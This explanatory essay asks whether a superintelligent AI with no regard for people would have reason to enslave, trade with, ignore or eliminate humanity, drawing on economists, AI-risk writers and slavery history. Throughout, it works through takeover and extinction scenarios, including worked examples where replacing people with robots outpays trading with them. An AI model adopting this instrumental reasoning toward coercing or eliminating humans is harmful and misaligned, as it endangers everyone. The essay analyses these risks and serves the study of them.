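# Would superintelligent machines have reason to eliminate humanity once humans are no longer useful to them?

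## The question and the argument behind it

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what very capable machines would do with people once the machines no longer needed human work. Some expect that the machines would not want to enslave anyone, because a robot would outperform any slave, but fear that they might discard people altogether for the same reason. Others argue from economics that people produce most when they are free to pursue their own interests, so a rational machine would do better to trade with them than to enslave or kill them.

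The economist Robert Murphy (2015) gave a blunt version of the economic reply in *I Will Fear No Evil*. He was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had been writing about the danger from superintelligent machines. Murphy argued that killing everyone would serve the machines worst, slavery would serve them better, and leaving people with private property and ownership of themselves would serve them best. To keep a machine friendly, he advised making sure that it had read David Ricardo, the economist behind the idea of comparative advantage (giving up less than someone else does to make a good, even if one is worse at making everything). The Foundation for Economic Education's *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016) similarly complained that people who fear that machines will displace humans "would benefit from a better understanding of basic economic theory".

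*Will AI find us useful to keep around?* takes the opposite view. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its short answer is: "Happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem." Both sides base their case on what would most efficiently achieve the machine's goals, and neither relies on the machine being kind.

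### What a machine could do with people

In this debate, a superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of thinking and planning. It would have final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, and instrumental reasons, which are reasons to do something because it serves another goal. Someone who wants a warm house has an instrumental reason to chop down a tree, even if they have no feelings about the tree. A misaligned machine has goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with what people want. Most of the dispute is about instrumental reasons, because nobody can say what a misaligned superintelligence's final goals would be, but agents with very different final goals would plausibly seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival. This idea is called the thesis of instrumental convergence.

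A superintelligent machine with people in its power could force them to work, trade with them, leave them alone (neither using nor helping them), or eliminate them. It might also combine these options, say by trading with a few engineers and ignoring everyone else, or switch between them as its needs changed. Comparing only two of the options can leave the question open. Proving that slavery is wasteful does little to show that humans would survive, since the machine could kill its slaves instead of keeping them. The case for elimination has to show that it is better for the machine than trade and neglect, as well as slavery.

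Elimination here means that machines cause human extinction, either deliberately or as a by-product of something else they do. It differs from a takeover, in which machines gain effectively all power against human wishes, and it may or may not follow one. After a takeover, machines could run most of the planet and let people go on living in some corner of it, and the question is whether they would have reason to do so.

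The distinction between deliberate killing and death as a by-product matters here. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort imagined catastrophes in which all or almost all humans die by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who: a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. When states, institutions or individuals supply the intention, the machines are closer to weapons, and their own reasons hardly matter. In the unintentional story, robots overtake people in nearly all paid work and then in politics, and become the main producers and consumers of everything. Farmland comes to earn more from solar panels than from crops, food runs short, and people have neither the money nor the votes to do anything about it. Nobody in the story has the goal of killing humanity, but the machines do kill some violent protesters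 "as pests", so even this story includes some deliberate killing.

Everyone dies either way, but a machine needs much less of a reason to kill people as a by-product than to kill them deliberately. Deliberate killing requires some reason to want people gone, whereas a machine that kills everyone by building solar panels needs only a reason to build them and no sufficient reason to avoid the side effect.

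Machines could also eliminate humanity more slowly, by causing birth rates to fall. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction of this kind, but it would count as elimination in the sense used here. The usual comparison is with horses. Murphy asked whether it ever occurs to anyone to wipe out the horses so that they stop eating up the Earth's resources. A commenter called Tel replied that people had largely done so once they had cars and tractors, and cited figures in which horse numbers began to fall around 1920. Murphy answered that the fall from the peak was about 60 per cent at worst, and that the figures did not cover the world. Neither had a proper census, so the numbers are rough. The example is still useful because horse numbers could fall without anyone wishing to be rid of horses, and the horses that remained did so partly because people enjoy keeping them. Another commenter thought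 the comparison failed because a horse produces nothing unless somebody uses it as a tool, while a human can make things and trade them.

### Early statements of the worry

By the 1960s, various people had proposed parts of the case for elimination, though they drew different conclusions. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on old AI forecasts, traced several of these parts to their sources. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", after which it would "no longer be necessary for people to work". He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. The argument for elimination starts from Good's remark about work, even though it sounds like a promise of leisure, because it implies that nobody would need human labour.

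Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be technically capable of any work a man can do. People often quote that line as an example of early hype but, as Muehlhauser points out, less often mention that Simon thought comparative advantage would settle who did which jobs. He expected people to keep the ones that involve rough physical surroundings, some kinds of open-ended problem solving and face-to-face service. So the economic reply is about as old as the worry. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described as "often discussed" the question of what to do if machines got smarter than people and started to take over. He thought the problem was a long way off, if it ever arose at all.

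The most famous early remark comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Brad Darrach's (1970) article for *Life* magazine about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT on what would follow if computers got control. Minsky supposedly said that people might never get it back and would survive at the machines' sufferance: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In this scenario machines take over without eliminating people, whose survival depends on the machines' fondness for them. Darrach also wrote that "there need be no question of computer malice". It would be enough for a computer in charge of the economy or of nuclear defences to rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. He also quoted Minsky as saying that switching off a system that runs a country's economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply.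 That 1970 concern was about human dependence on machines, whereas the present question is about what happens once machines no longer depend on humans.

*Life* printed the pets remark as Minsky's, but whether he said it is unknown. The many writers who quote it as his are trusting Darrach's article, which is unreliable. Muehlhauser reports that Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, later complained of "many direct quotes that were imaginary or completely out of context". According to Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations that Darrach had attributed to him. In a later interview, Minsky said one quotation, which predicted a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, was "made up". Darrach also got the robot's name wrong (it was Shakey) and called Alan Turing "Ronald". But none of the specific denials that Muehlhauser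 found concerns the pets remark, and in 2016 he was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal.

### The argument in premises

Put in order, the case for elimination runs as follows.

1. Machines come to do everything useful that people do, at lower cost.
2. Leaving people alive costs the machines something or endangers them.
3. No law or rival makes elimination too costly.
4. The machines do not value people for their own sake.
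5. So the machines have more reason to eliminate people than to keep them.

A little algebra shows how the pieces fit. Measure everything by how far it helps or hinders the machines' goals. Let *B* be the benefit they get from what people do for them, *W* the weight they put on people's lives for their own sake, *K* the cost of eliminating people (including any penalty from law or rivals), and *U* the cost of keeping people, which is their upkeep in land, energy and other resources plus whatever danger they pose. The machines have more reason to eliminate people than to keep them when

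*U* > *B* + *W* + *K*.

Premise 1 is supposed to bring *B* down to about zero, premise 2 makes *U* greater than zero, premise 3 keeps *K* small and premise 4 sets *W* to zero. Premise 3 has a small gap, because elimination would take some effort even if the machines were able to do it and no law or rival stood in the way. *K* should also include that effort.

The argument is less decisive as an inequality than it sounds in prose. All four quantities might be tiny to a machine with enormous resources, so the answer depends on comparing small numbers, and words like "useless" or "cheap" don't settle which is smaller. The inequality also has to hold for every way of keeping people. Forced labour, trade and neglect each have their own *B* and *U*. Under neglect, *B* is zero from the start, and *U* is only the value of the space and materials that people take up, plus the danger.

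A defender of cooperation can dispute any of the four premises. The direct way to deny premise 1 is to say that people would remain useful. Murphy was astonished at how little Alexander and his readers valued "billions of humans" as help for a program that needs hardware to survive. If Anyone Builds It answers with chess, where a human and an AI playing together beat a human alone but lose to an AI alone, and with medicine, where doctors who consult an AI often diagnose worse than the AI would by itself. The site adds that if the machine wanted different viewpoints, it could design AI minds that were far more varied than humans and cheaper to run. The chess and medical examples are fair evidence that a human can worsen an AI's performance on a single task, but they don't show what happens when a machine has many tasks and limited capacity. In that case, a defender can appeal to comparative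 advantage, accepting premise 1 entirely while still denying that *B* is zero.

Against premise 2, the defender says that people cost a superintelligence too little to bother about, and that peaceful people are no danger to it. Here Murphy makes a large concession. The machines would learn, he writes, that people had devoted years and billions of dollars to plans for murdering such a being in its infancy, and could quite rationally conclude that it was "either us or them". His ranking of freedom over slavery over genocide therefore holds only if the machines don't see people as a threat. (He blames the people who worry about AI for this, which may be unfair to them, but the logic is the same whoever is to blame.)

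People who deny premise 3 usually suppose that there would be many machines, that they would need rules of property and contract among themselves, and that rules letting the strong seize what the weak own would threaten most of the machines too. People who deny premise 4 need to suppose only that the machines would care a little about humans, since a small *W* could outweigh a small *U*. Humans might then survive as pets, for example.

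The argument depends on all four premises, so it fails if any one of them is wrong by a large enough margin. A small margin may not be enough, because a machine that benefited slightly from people would still have reason to eliminate them if the land under their cities were worth more to it.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI would bother keeping humanity around only if people were the best available way to satisfy one of its preferences. This is true of a machine that puts all land and energy to the best possible use. A machine with more modest aims might tolerate an imperfect use of some land, and people would then survive if ignoring them took less effort than removing them.

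### Having a reason and acting on it

Murphy's main complaint about the discussion on Alexander's blog was that it offered very little argument leading from machines that *could* kill humanity to machines that *would choose* to. He had a point, since the comment he quotes at length is about whether an AI could keep its power supply if people tried to cut it off, which has no bearing on what the AI would want to do. The argument above assumes that the machines could eliminate humanity, because this makes the question of their reasons easier to see.

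The four premises concern a certain kind of machine, and someone could accept them all without knowing how likely anyone is to build one. Even a machine of that kind might have other reasons that outweigh its reason to eliminate humanity, or might put off the decision for a very long time because something else mattered more.

If Anyone Builds It counts scenarios to get from an AI's reasons for eliminating humanity to the likelihood that it would. The site argues that there are far more scenarios in which an AI does something else than scenarios in which it builds a flourishing human civilisation. This seems too quick. A count of scenarios gives a probability only if we also specify how likely each one is, and developers are at least trying to make some likelier than others. A flourishing civilisation built by the AI is also a much narrower outcome than human survival. The other scenarios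 include futures in which the AI pursues a goal that no human shares but never eliminates humanity.

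## Whether a machine would want forced human labour

Murphy's ranking of freedom above slavery, and slavery above genocide, starts from an economic claim he made in *I Will Fear No Evil*, that slavery is "grossly inefficient" and makes just about everybody poorer, not only the slaves. He thought it left the average white Southerner of 1859 worse off, and that even plantation owners gained less than one might suppose, since they had to pay traders for the people they owned. He applied the same economics to superintelligent machines on his podcast, the Bob Murphy Show.

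Murphy was very probably answering Alexander's essay on overconfidence at Slate Star Codex, as a commenter under Murphy's post quotes the essay's passage about the Boston phone book. Alexander criticised people who put the chance of dangerous AI this century at one in a million or less. He cited experiments in which people who claimed that much certainty about true-or-false questions were wrong about 5 per cent of the time. He also got a figure of a couple of per cent by multiplying estimates from a survey of much-cited AI researchers: a more than 70 per cent chance of human-level AI within a century, a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence after that, and a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe.

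Alexander's case doesn't depend on what a machine would want. A reader who was 90 per cent convinced by Murphy's economics would still have to put the risk well above one in a million.

### What force does badly

Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that someone who cannot own anything has no interest except to eat as much and work as little as possible. The economics blog Antidismal (2007) describes this as a complaint about the lack of proper incentives.

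Suppose a forced worker could pick 150 pounds of cotton a day. If she picks that much today, the overseer will expect the same tomorrow and punish her for less, so she does better to let him believe that her limit is 100. He may suspect that she is holding back, but to find out by how much, he has to have her watched, and whoever watches her has to be fed. It is even harder for him to find out what she knows than how hard she is trying. If she thinks of a quicker way to carry the baskets, she gains nothing by mentioning it and may be given a higher quota. Smith thought slaves seldom invented anything, partly because a master would take a labour-saving suggestion for laziness. A free worker who keeps some of what she produces has reason to work hard and to use what she knows.

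These problems are worse in some jobs than in others. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguished work that mainly needs effort from work that mainly needs care. Pain and fear raise a person's arousal, which helps with hauling or digging but makes people clumsy at delicate work. He cites an estimate that no more than 20 to 25 per cent of trained soldiers manage to fire their rifles when under attack. A frightened or resentful worker can also break things. Fenoaltea estimated that an American slave worked with about $200 worth of buildings, tools, animals and other property that malice or neglect could ruin, a quarter of the price of an average slave. The master of a Roman vineyard had much more to lose, because planting the vines cost about as much per slave as the slave himself.

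The same division could appear inside a single workplace. In the mines at Potosí in the late colonial period, according to a study Fenoaltea cites, unfree workers did the carrying and grinding, while the skilled pick-men at the seam were all free. Some slaves did do skilled work, and a skilled blacksmith sold for 55 per cent more than a prime field hand, according to an Econlib encyclopedia article. But Fenoaltea argues that a master who wanted careful work had to rely more on rewards and less on pain.

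The limits of pain as a motivator would discourage a machine from forcing humans to work. Pain is most effective for work like hauling and digging, which engines took over long ago. The human work that a machine would find hardest to replace is presumably careful work, which pain is least able to compel.

### The plantation figures

Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's *Time on the Cross* (1974) concluded that slave plantations were efficient farms, which Smith's argument alone cannot explain. They had expected to spend a few weeks on the 1860 census and confirm that Smith was right. Antidismal quotes Fogel recalling that their crude index showed southern slave agriculture to be 9 per cent more efficient than free northern agriculture. When they reworked the analysis, the gap grew to 39 per cent. Fogel says they still suspected a flaw in their analysis.

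They reported that southern agriculture produced 35 per cent more output than northern family farms from the same inputs, and credited the plantations' large scale, effective management, and intensive use of labour and capital. A comparison within the South is more useful, because comparing South with North mixes the effects of slavery with those of soil and weather. San José State University's summary of the book puts southern farms with free labour about 9 per cent ahead of the North, and the Econlib article puts slave plantations 40 per cent ahead. Dividing 1.40 by 1.09 makes the plantations roughly 28 per cent more efficient than free farms in the same region.

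These figures measure efficiency rather than profit. A business that pays its workers nothing can make money while wasting much of what they could do. *Slavery Revisited* (Minding the Campus, 2024) points out that economists already knew slavery was profitable, because several scholars had shown it two decades before. The claim that slaves produced more than free farmers did from the same land and equipment is more surprising, and it is the one Murphy has to worry about.

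Critics doubted that the figures could prove this. A review in The New York Review of Books objected that the index is essentially a ratio of output to input, that Fogel and Engerman tested it only for 1860, and that it could not support their conclusions. Cotton and corn are usually added together by price, so a year in which cotton sells well will make cotton plantations look efficient even if nobody on them works any better than before.

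In a review at Libertarianism.org, *Fogel & Engerman, "Time on the Cross"*, the reviewer asked why, if big farms with organised gangs of workers were so productive, nobody ran them profitably with free labour after the Civil War. The reviewer thought Fogel and Engerman had no convincing answer.

A harsher explanation of the output is that torture forced out effort that workers would otherwise have hidden. *Baptism by Blood Cotton* (Pseudoerasmus, 2014) quotes the historian Edward Baptist's claim that slave owners measured each person's work, watched continuously and adjusted torture to the results. On this view, pickers had to invent faster methods to avoid punishment. Other economic historians, including Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, attribute most of the increase in picking speed to better varieties of cotton, so it is unclear how much the torture added. Still, the evidence doesn't justify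 assuming that forced workers always produce less.

### Who gains from force

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model that explains how slavery can produce high output without being efficient. An employer chooses how much force *g* to use, which can include guards, weapons, confiscated papers and courts that favour him. Force costs him *ηχ*(*g*), where *η* is high if force is expensive (because slavery is illegal, for instance) and *χ* rises faster and faster as *g* grows. A worker who rejects his terms gets *ū* − *g*, where *ū* is her outside option, or what she could earn elsewhere. So the more force he uses, the worse the terms she will accept. If she accepts, she chooses her effort *a*, which is the probability that her work succeeds. The employer can see whether the work succeeded but not her effort, so he pays her for success and punishes her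 for failure.

His best choice of force satisfies

*χ*′(*g*) = *a*/*η*,

where *χ*′(*g*) measures how steeply the cost is rising. The harder he wants her to work, the more force he uses. This may seem odd, since one might expect force to replace hard work or hard work to make force unnecessary. The explanation is that a hard-working person succeeds often and he has to pay her each time, so he saves more by using force to push down her pay.

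In this model, force always raises effort, which is consistent with Fogel and Engerman's numbers, but it also always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker. When force is cheap enough, employers push workers past the point where the extra output is worth the strain. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this explains why gang labour disappeared after the war. Planters had been forcing a pace of work that free people would not accept for a wage the planters found worth paying.

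So Murphy can call slavery inefficient even if plantations produced a great deal. But in the model, the worker bears the loss. The employer could choose to use no force (*g* = 0) but never does, because the first bit of force costs him almost nothing and saves him wages. A misaligned machine that puts no weight on people's lives would be in the employer's position and would ignore the worker's misery.

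The slave trade shows how much private gain can differ from total gain. Khan (2022) compared a generous estimate of what slaves produced in the West Indies with a low estimate of what the same labour produced in West Africa. Even on these assumptions, the cost of the voyages and the deaths of slaves wiped out any gain in world output, yet the trade went on for centuries.

Murphy's remark about plantation owners has a similar weakness, because they had to buy their slaves and a machine that had taken over the world would not. The owners may well have gained little after paying for them. Wahl reports in *Slavery in the United States* that masters earned rates of return on slaves comparable to those on other assets, as one would expect if the purchase price already reflected most of what an owner could extract. In that case, much of the gain went to whoever first captured or sold the slaves.

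Murphy does connect total efficiency to the master's own interests. If a woman produces more as a free person than as a slave, she could buy her freedom out of the difference and leave both sides richer. In *Slavery Can't Last in an Otherwise Free Market*, Murphy (2014) compared this to a law that gave everyone's cigarettes to non-smokers. Smokers would soon buy them back, and he expected market forces to give slaves back ownership of themselves in the same way. A commenter asked whether this assumed that masters value slaves only for what they produce. It does, and a machine with a final goal of having servants would not sell them. Most imaginable machines would have no such goal, so the assumption seems more reasonable for them than for people.

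The historical evidence for self-purchase on plantations is poor. Fenoaltea checked two cases in which the economist John Moes thought planters had let slaves buy their freedom. Both involved the same man, John McDonogh, whose slaves were skilled builders in a construction and brickmaking business. McDonogh also refused an offer of $5,000 for a man who was buying his freedom for $600, which looks more like charity than profit-seeking. Ordinary plantation slaves had no hope of raising the money.

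A superintelligent master might do better by demanding a fixed tribute from each town and letting people decide how to pay it. They would keep everything above the tribute, so they would have a reason to work hard and use what they know. This falls well short of the self-ownership Murphy had in mind, but it supports his view that a clever master would see the point of leaving people some freedom.

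On the other hand, a takeover would remove one of the usual limits on force. *The economics of child soldiering* (Blattman, 2010) explains why some armed groups reward their recruits while others coerce them. Able people have good alternatives and will run away if threatened. After a takeover, people might have nowhere to run. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, workers face more force and exert more effort when their alternatives are worse or force is cheaper. An economist writing at Econlib (2016) concluded that, without sympathy, abject defeat in wars between humans would lead to slavery. He thought the United States would not enslave Canada even if it were profitable, because hardly any American would consider it, but a misaligned machine might not share that scruple.

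### When the supervisor is a superintelligence

Much of the case for free labour depends on a human overseer being unable to tell a tired worker from a lazy one or to be everywhere at once. A superintelligence could assign a small AI to watch each worker's every movement and estimate quite accurately what that person can do, so it would soon notice if a cotton picker was only pretending that 100 pounds was her limit.

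Acemoglu and Wolitzky discuss what happens in their model if the employer can simply dictate effort. He then chooses the efficient amount, at which a little more output would be worth exactly the extra toil. Their formula for this case implies that force improves the employer's payoff by

*g* − *ηχ*(*g*),

which is what he saves in pay minus what the force costs him. For small amounts of force this is positive. Perfect supervision would therefore remove the waste of effort that made slavery look foolish, and the master would still gain by paying less. He would hardly need to punish anyone either, since nobody could shirk without his knowing.

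Close monitoring would also help limit sabotage. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that coerced workers have a reason to damage their employer's equipment and to avoid learning skills useful only to that employer, because employers drive productive workers harder. Cameras would catch most of the damage. Getting workers to learn the skills would be more difficult, since a machine can see that someone lacks a skill and still be unable to make her want to learn it.

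A very patient machine might breed human workers to be docile. An economist at Econlib (2016) argued that if people bred software copies of human minds for docility, as they have farm animals, they would have little reason to fear an organised rebellion. He expected humans to control these minds. Breeding docile humans would take generations, though, and by then the machine could probably have built robots that did the work better.

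Part of Murphy's argument applies even to a perfect supervisor, because watching workers doesn't reveal the ideas they keep to themselves. While people know useful things that the machine doesn't, such as the quirks of an old power station, giving them freedom and a share of the proceeds may be the best way to get them to tell it.

But it does depend on people knowing something the machine doesn't. A machine that can direct every step of a job already has the knowledge the job requires, and needs the worker only for physical labour. It could then force her to work without losing much, or replace her with a robot. So as the machine learns more, supervising people becomes easier but less worthwhile.

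### Whether freedom beats replacement

Let *F* be the machine's gain from dealing with free people, *S* its gain from forcing them to work, and *R* its gain from using the same land, energy and materials without people. In the earlier inequality, *F* and *S* are two possible values of the benefit *B*, and *R* is the part of the cost *U* that comes from people's upkeep. These quantities exclude danger, the cost of elimination and any concern for people.

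Everything about the productivity of freedom supports *F* > *S*. To be safe from elimination on these grounds, people need *F* > *R*.

In this example with invented numbers, a thousand people live in a valley, and the machine measures its yearly gains in units of whatever it wants. If the people are free, they produce 100 units and keep 70, and the machine gains 30 through trade. If it forces them to work, they hide their skills and produce only 60. The machine uses 25 of those to keep them alive and 15 to supervise them, so it gains 20. If it clears the valley and fills it with solar panels and robots, it gets 500 units and uses 100 to run them, so it gains 400.

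| What the machine does with the valley | Output | Costs, or what people keep | Machine's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades with free people | 100 | 70 | *F* = 30 |
| Forces people to work | 60 | 40 | *S* = 20 |
| Uses the valley without people | 500 | 100 | *R* = 400 |

Murphy would be right about slavery in this valley, since the machine would get 50% more from free people than from enslaved ones. But it would still get 370 units a year less from free people than from robots. If people became twice as productive and kept the same share, *F* would rise only to 60. They would have to become more than 13 times as productive to match the robots.

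The result depends on the numbers. If the valley were a remote desert where panels and robots brought in only 10 units after costs, the machine would do best by trading with the people there. Nobody knows what *R* would be for the places where people live, or how much of their output a machine would want.

In the same example, the machine would keep people alive as slaves if forced labour somehow brought it 450 units. Proving that slavery is wasteful therefore removes one possible reason to keep them alive. Murphy needs a separate argument for his claim that slavery makes more sense than genocide, which amounts to *S* > *R*. His point about the machine's hardware holds while people are needed to maintain it, but weakens as robots take over that work.

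The history of slavery can't settle the matter either, because it is nearly all about *F* and *S*. A cotton planter had no robots, so his land would have produced almost nothing without workers. *R* was therefore close to zero for him, and he had good reason to want people in the fields. Fenoaltea mentions in a note the case in which labour is so plentiful that an extra worker produces no more than he needs to live on. There would then be "no point to owning men". A planter in that position could let his slaves go and lose nothing, but the machine in the valley would also have a better use for the land the people there live on.

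Darien, one of Murphy's commenters, thought that even a machine able to replace everyone with robots would notice how inefficient that was. The resources needed for the change could matter. Suppose that clearing the valley and building the robots took 1,000 units. At 370 extra units a year, the machine would recover them in less than three years and then be ahead for as long as the panels lasted. It would have reason to keep people instead only if the change took an enormous number of units, or if it had a better use for the 1,000.

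Other commenters under *I Will Fear No Evil* saw that replacement was the real difficulty. Tel argued that Ricardo's reasoning takes each side's productive capacity as fixed, whereas a machine could use the resources that sustain people to build more robots. Silas Barta doubted that comparative advantage helps you when the other party can "get more of everything by turning your body into something else". Murphy answered Barta only with a joke about how little his readers valued the lives of horses.

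## Whether trade with humans would still pay

Murphy wanted machines to read David Ricardo because Ricardo showed, in the early nineteenth century, that a country can gain by trading with a neighbour that is worse at making everything. If his reasoning carries over to machines and people, a superintelligence could be better than people at every job and still gain from trading with them.

### Hot dogs and buns

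In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky uses two imaginary countries to show how comparative advantage works, before arguing that it won't save anyone. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania is slower at both, needing 10 hours to make the same number of either. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

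Without trade, Freedonia makes three batches of hot dogs and two of buns, which takes

3 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 26 hours.

Sylvania makes the same number of batches, which takes

3 × 10 + 2 × 10 = 50 hours.

Now suppose that Freedonia makes 60 buns and only 15 hot dogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. Freedonia spends 4 × 4 + 1.5 × 6 = 25 hours, and Sylvania spends 4.5 × 10 = 45. Freedonia then trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country ends up with 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia has saved 1 hour and Sylvania 5.

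The saving comes from a difference in opportunity cost. In the time Freedonia takes to make one hot dog, it could make 2.25 buns. Sylvania gives up only 1.5 buns for each hot dog, so its opportunity cost is lower, even though Sylvanians take longer to make one. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog leaves both countries better off. Yudkowsky's price of 2 buns gives Sylvania most of the benefit. At 1.6 buns, Freedonia would save 2.6 hours and Sylvania only 1. The opportunity costs don't determine which of these prices the countries would agree on.

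### Why machines might hire people

J. Storrs Hall applied this reasoning to machines in his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. Even if AIs become much more productive than people, he wrote, "it will remain to their advantage to trade with us". A LibraryThing reviewer was unconvinced, because people trade little with the great apes, and future machines may be even further from people than people are from apes.

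Séb Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind, made a similar case in 2025 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual job a person can. He built a web tool that divides work between 10 people and 10 AIs. Even if the AIs are much better at every task, the division of work that produces the most still gives people something to do. In one version, the AIs do research while the people make furniture and give one another therapy. Krier also said that comparative advantage was not enough to ensure that people flourish, but some critics still took him to be claiming that trade would make advanced AI safe.

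Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, expects people to have plenty of well-paid work, even though he accepts that AI "may someday get better than humans at every conceivable task". *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes this passage to disagree with it. Smith's argument relies on a limited supply of computer chips, which means that an AI doing one job is not available for another.

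Suppose an AI can do a bookkeeper's day of work in one minute, but could earn $50 in that minute by designing medicines. A firm that takes the AI off medicines to do its accounts loses $50, so it would rather pay a human bookkeeper anything up to $50 a day. She keeps her job even though the AI is far better at bookkeeping, because the AI's time is worth more when it designs medicines. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* makes the same point about radiologists. In the time a computer would spend on a difficult judgement about one patient, it could read thousands of other scans, so it makes sense to leave the judgement to the radiologist.

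Some writers on economics also appeal to history. Machines have taken over almost all the tasks that people did in 1800, yet by these writers' estimate workers still receive 50 to 60 per cent of national income. An obvious objection is that a loom replaces only weavers, whereas a general AI could learn any job. The reply is that unskilled workers have already faced such competitors, because population growth and better transport over the past three centuries have exposed them to competition from huge numbers of cleverer people. Unskilled workers still grew richer, because the cleverer people had more valuable work to do than assembly-line jobs.

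The comparison with clever people works up to a point, but a clever person needs about as much food and housing as an unskilled one and takes some twenty years to raise. When engineers' wages are high, nobody can make a million more engineers overnight from the labourers' food supply. Krier's tool has a related limitation. It fixes the number of AIs at 10, so their owner has to save them for the most important jobs. An owner who can cheaply make an eleventh has less need to do that.

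### What the arithmetic leaves out

The hot dog example takes Sylvania's hours of labour as given, without considering what the Sylvanians eat or whether Freedonia could use their land. Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour "goes on existing", when in reality it isn't always profitable to pay a worker enough to live on.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* identifies another assumption, that each country is free to keep to itself. This matters because the gains from trade are measured against what each country would have on its own. In Ricardo's example, England needs 220 hours to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. Both gain by specialising, and either can refuse. The post then imagines a model by Ricardo's evil twin, in which the dictator of England conquers Portugal and decides what everyone there will make. The dictator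 would still do well to give each country the work that suits it best. But whether the Portuguese gain depends on what he wants, and their alternative to working for him is death instead of self-sufficiency. So a conqueror could use comparative advantage to plan his subjects' work without having any reason to pay them.

The example also assumes that trading takes no time. Freedonia saves only 1 hour, so if it had to spend 2 hours ordering, checking and collecting the hot dogs, it would do better to make its own. People would be slow partners for a machine that thinks thousands of times faster than they do, and parts of the machine might sit idle while it waited for them. They would also be unreliable. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* raises the quality and reliability of human work as an objection to Noah Smith. If each worker brings the machine 10 units a year, but one in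 a hundred hates machines and destroys equipment worth 2,000 units a year, the machine loses an average of 20 units per worker to sabotage, twice what it gains from hiring each one.

A superintelligence could presumably reduce these costs. It could place requests well ahead and do other work while it waited, just as firms order parts from slow suppliers months in advance, and a small AI could handle its dealings with people using few resources. More importantly, high trading costs would give it a reason to stop trading with people, but not to eliminate them. If it found people too slow or too unreliable to hire, it could ignore them, as long as they used none of its resources and did it no harm.

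### Earning less than one's upkeep

Keeping people alive takes land, energy and food, though. Comparative advantage implies that there is some job worth giving them at some wage, but that wage might be too low to live on.

If chips became so plentiful that a minute of computing was worth only 50 cents in its next best use, nobody would pay the bookkeeper more than 50 cents a day. She would still have a comparative advantage in bookkeeping, as she did at $50, but if food and shelter cost $10 a day, she couldn't survive on her earnings.

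Restrepo gives a general version of this in a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on the economics of transformative AI. In his model, AGI allows computers to do all the relevant work, and the amount of computing power grows over time. Wages then approach the opportunity cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. This share can fall without wages falling. If the economy grows a thousandfold while wages stay the same, labour's share will almost vanish, but nobody will be poorer. Survival depends on how wages compare with the cost of keeping a person alive.

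Upkeep could also become cheaper, since machines that produce everything more efficiently would produce food more efficiently. A commenter on *Why I'm worried about job loss* asks whether the price of labour or the price of what people need would fall faster. The post replies to the writer David Oks, who thinks the panic about AI and jobs is overblown, and it argues that he could be right about comparative advantage even if ordinary people lose out.

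Food and housing need land and energy, and machines would need both too. Noah Smith says his argument holds only if AIs and people don't compete for the same scarce resources. If a farm had to outbid a data centre for electricity, food could become more expensive while wages fell. This is roughly what happens in Critch and Tsimerman's story, in which solar panels displace crops.

Children, many of the very old and some disabled people already consume more than they could earn. They survive because relatives care about them or because governments tax others to support them. If machines did everything better and more cheaply, nearly everyone who works for a living might be in the same position. Their survival would then depend on *W*, the weight that machines put on people's lives, or on humans who still had the wealth and power to support them.

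### A better trading partner

A machine that could do as it liked would also have to decide whether the resources people consume could be put to better use. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, point out that the trade argument assumes machines would lack either the will or the opportunity to eliminate people and replace them with a better trading partner. Humans already do something like this to other species when they clear a forest to build houses.

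This can happen even when trade is profitable. Suppose that Freedonia's workers are machines and Sylvania's are people, and that hot dogs and buns take as many hours to make as before. Suppose also that the land, energy and materials that keep the Sylvanians alive while they make their hot dogs could run Freedonia's machines for an extra 20 hours, a figure invented for this example. The table leaves out the resources needed to get rid of the Sylvanians and any danger they might pose.

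| What Freedonia does | Hours spent on its hot dogs and buns | Extra hours from Sylvania's resources | Net hours spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to itself | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| Trades with the Sylvanians | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Replaces them with machines | 26 | 20 | 6 |

Trade saves Freedonia 1 hour compared with keeping to itself, as Ricardo's reasoning implies, but replacing the Sylvanians saves it 19 hours more than trade does. The Sylvanians could offer a lower price, but even at 1.5 buns per hot dog, the lowest price at which they don't lose by trading, Freedonia would save only 3 hours compared with keeping to itself. At Yudkowsky's price, trade would protect the Sylvanians only if their resources could run the machines for less than 1 hour. This is the earlier comparison of *F* with *R* in the valley, except that here the gain from trade comes from Ricardo's arithmetic.

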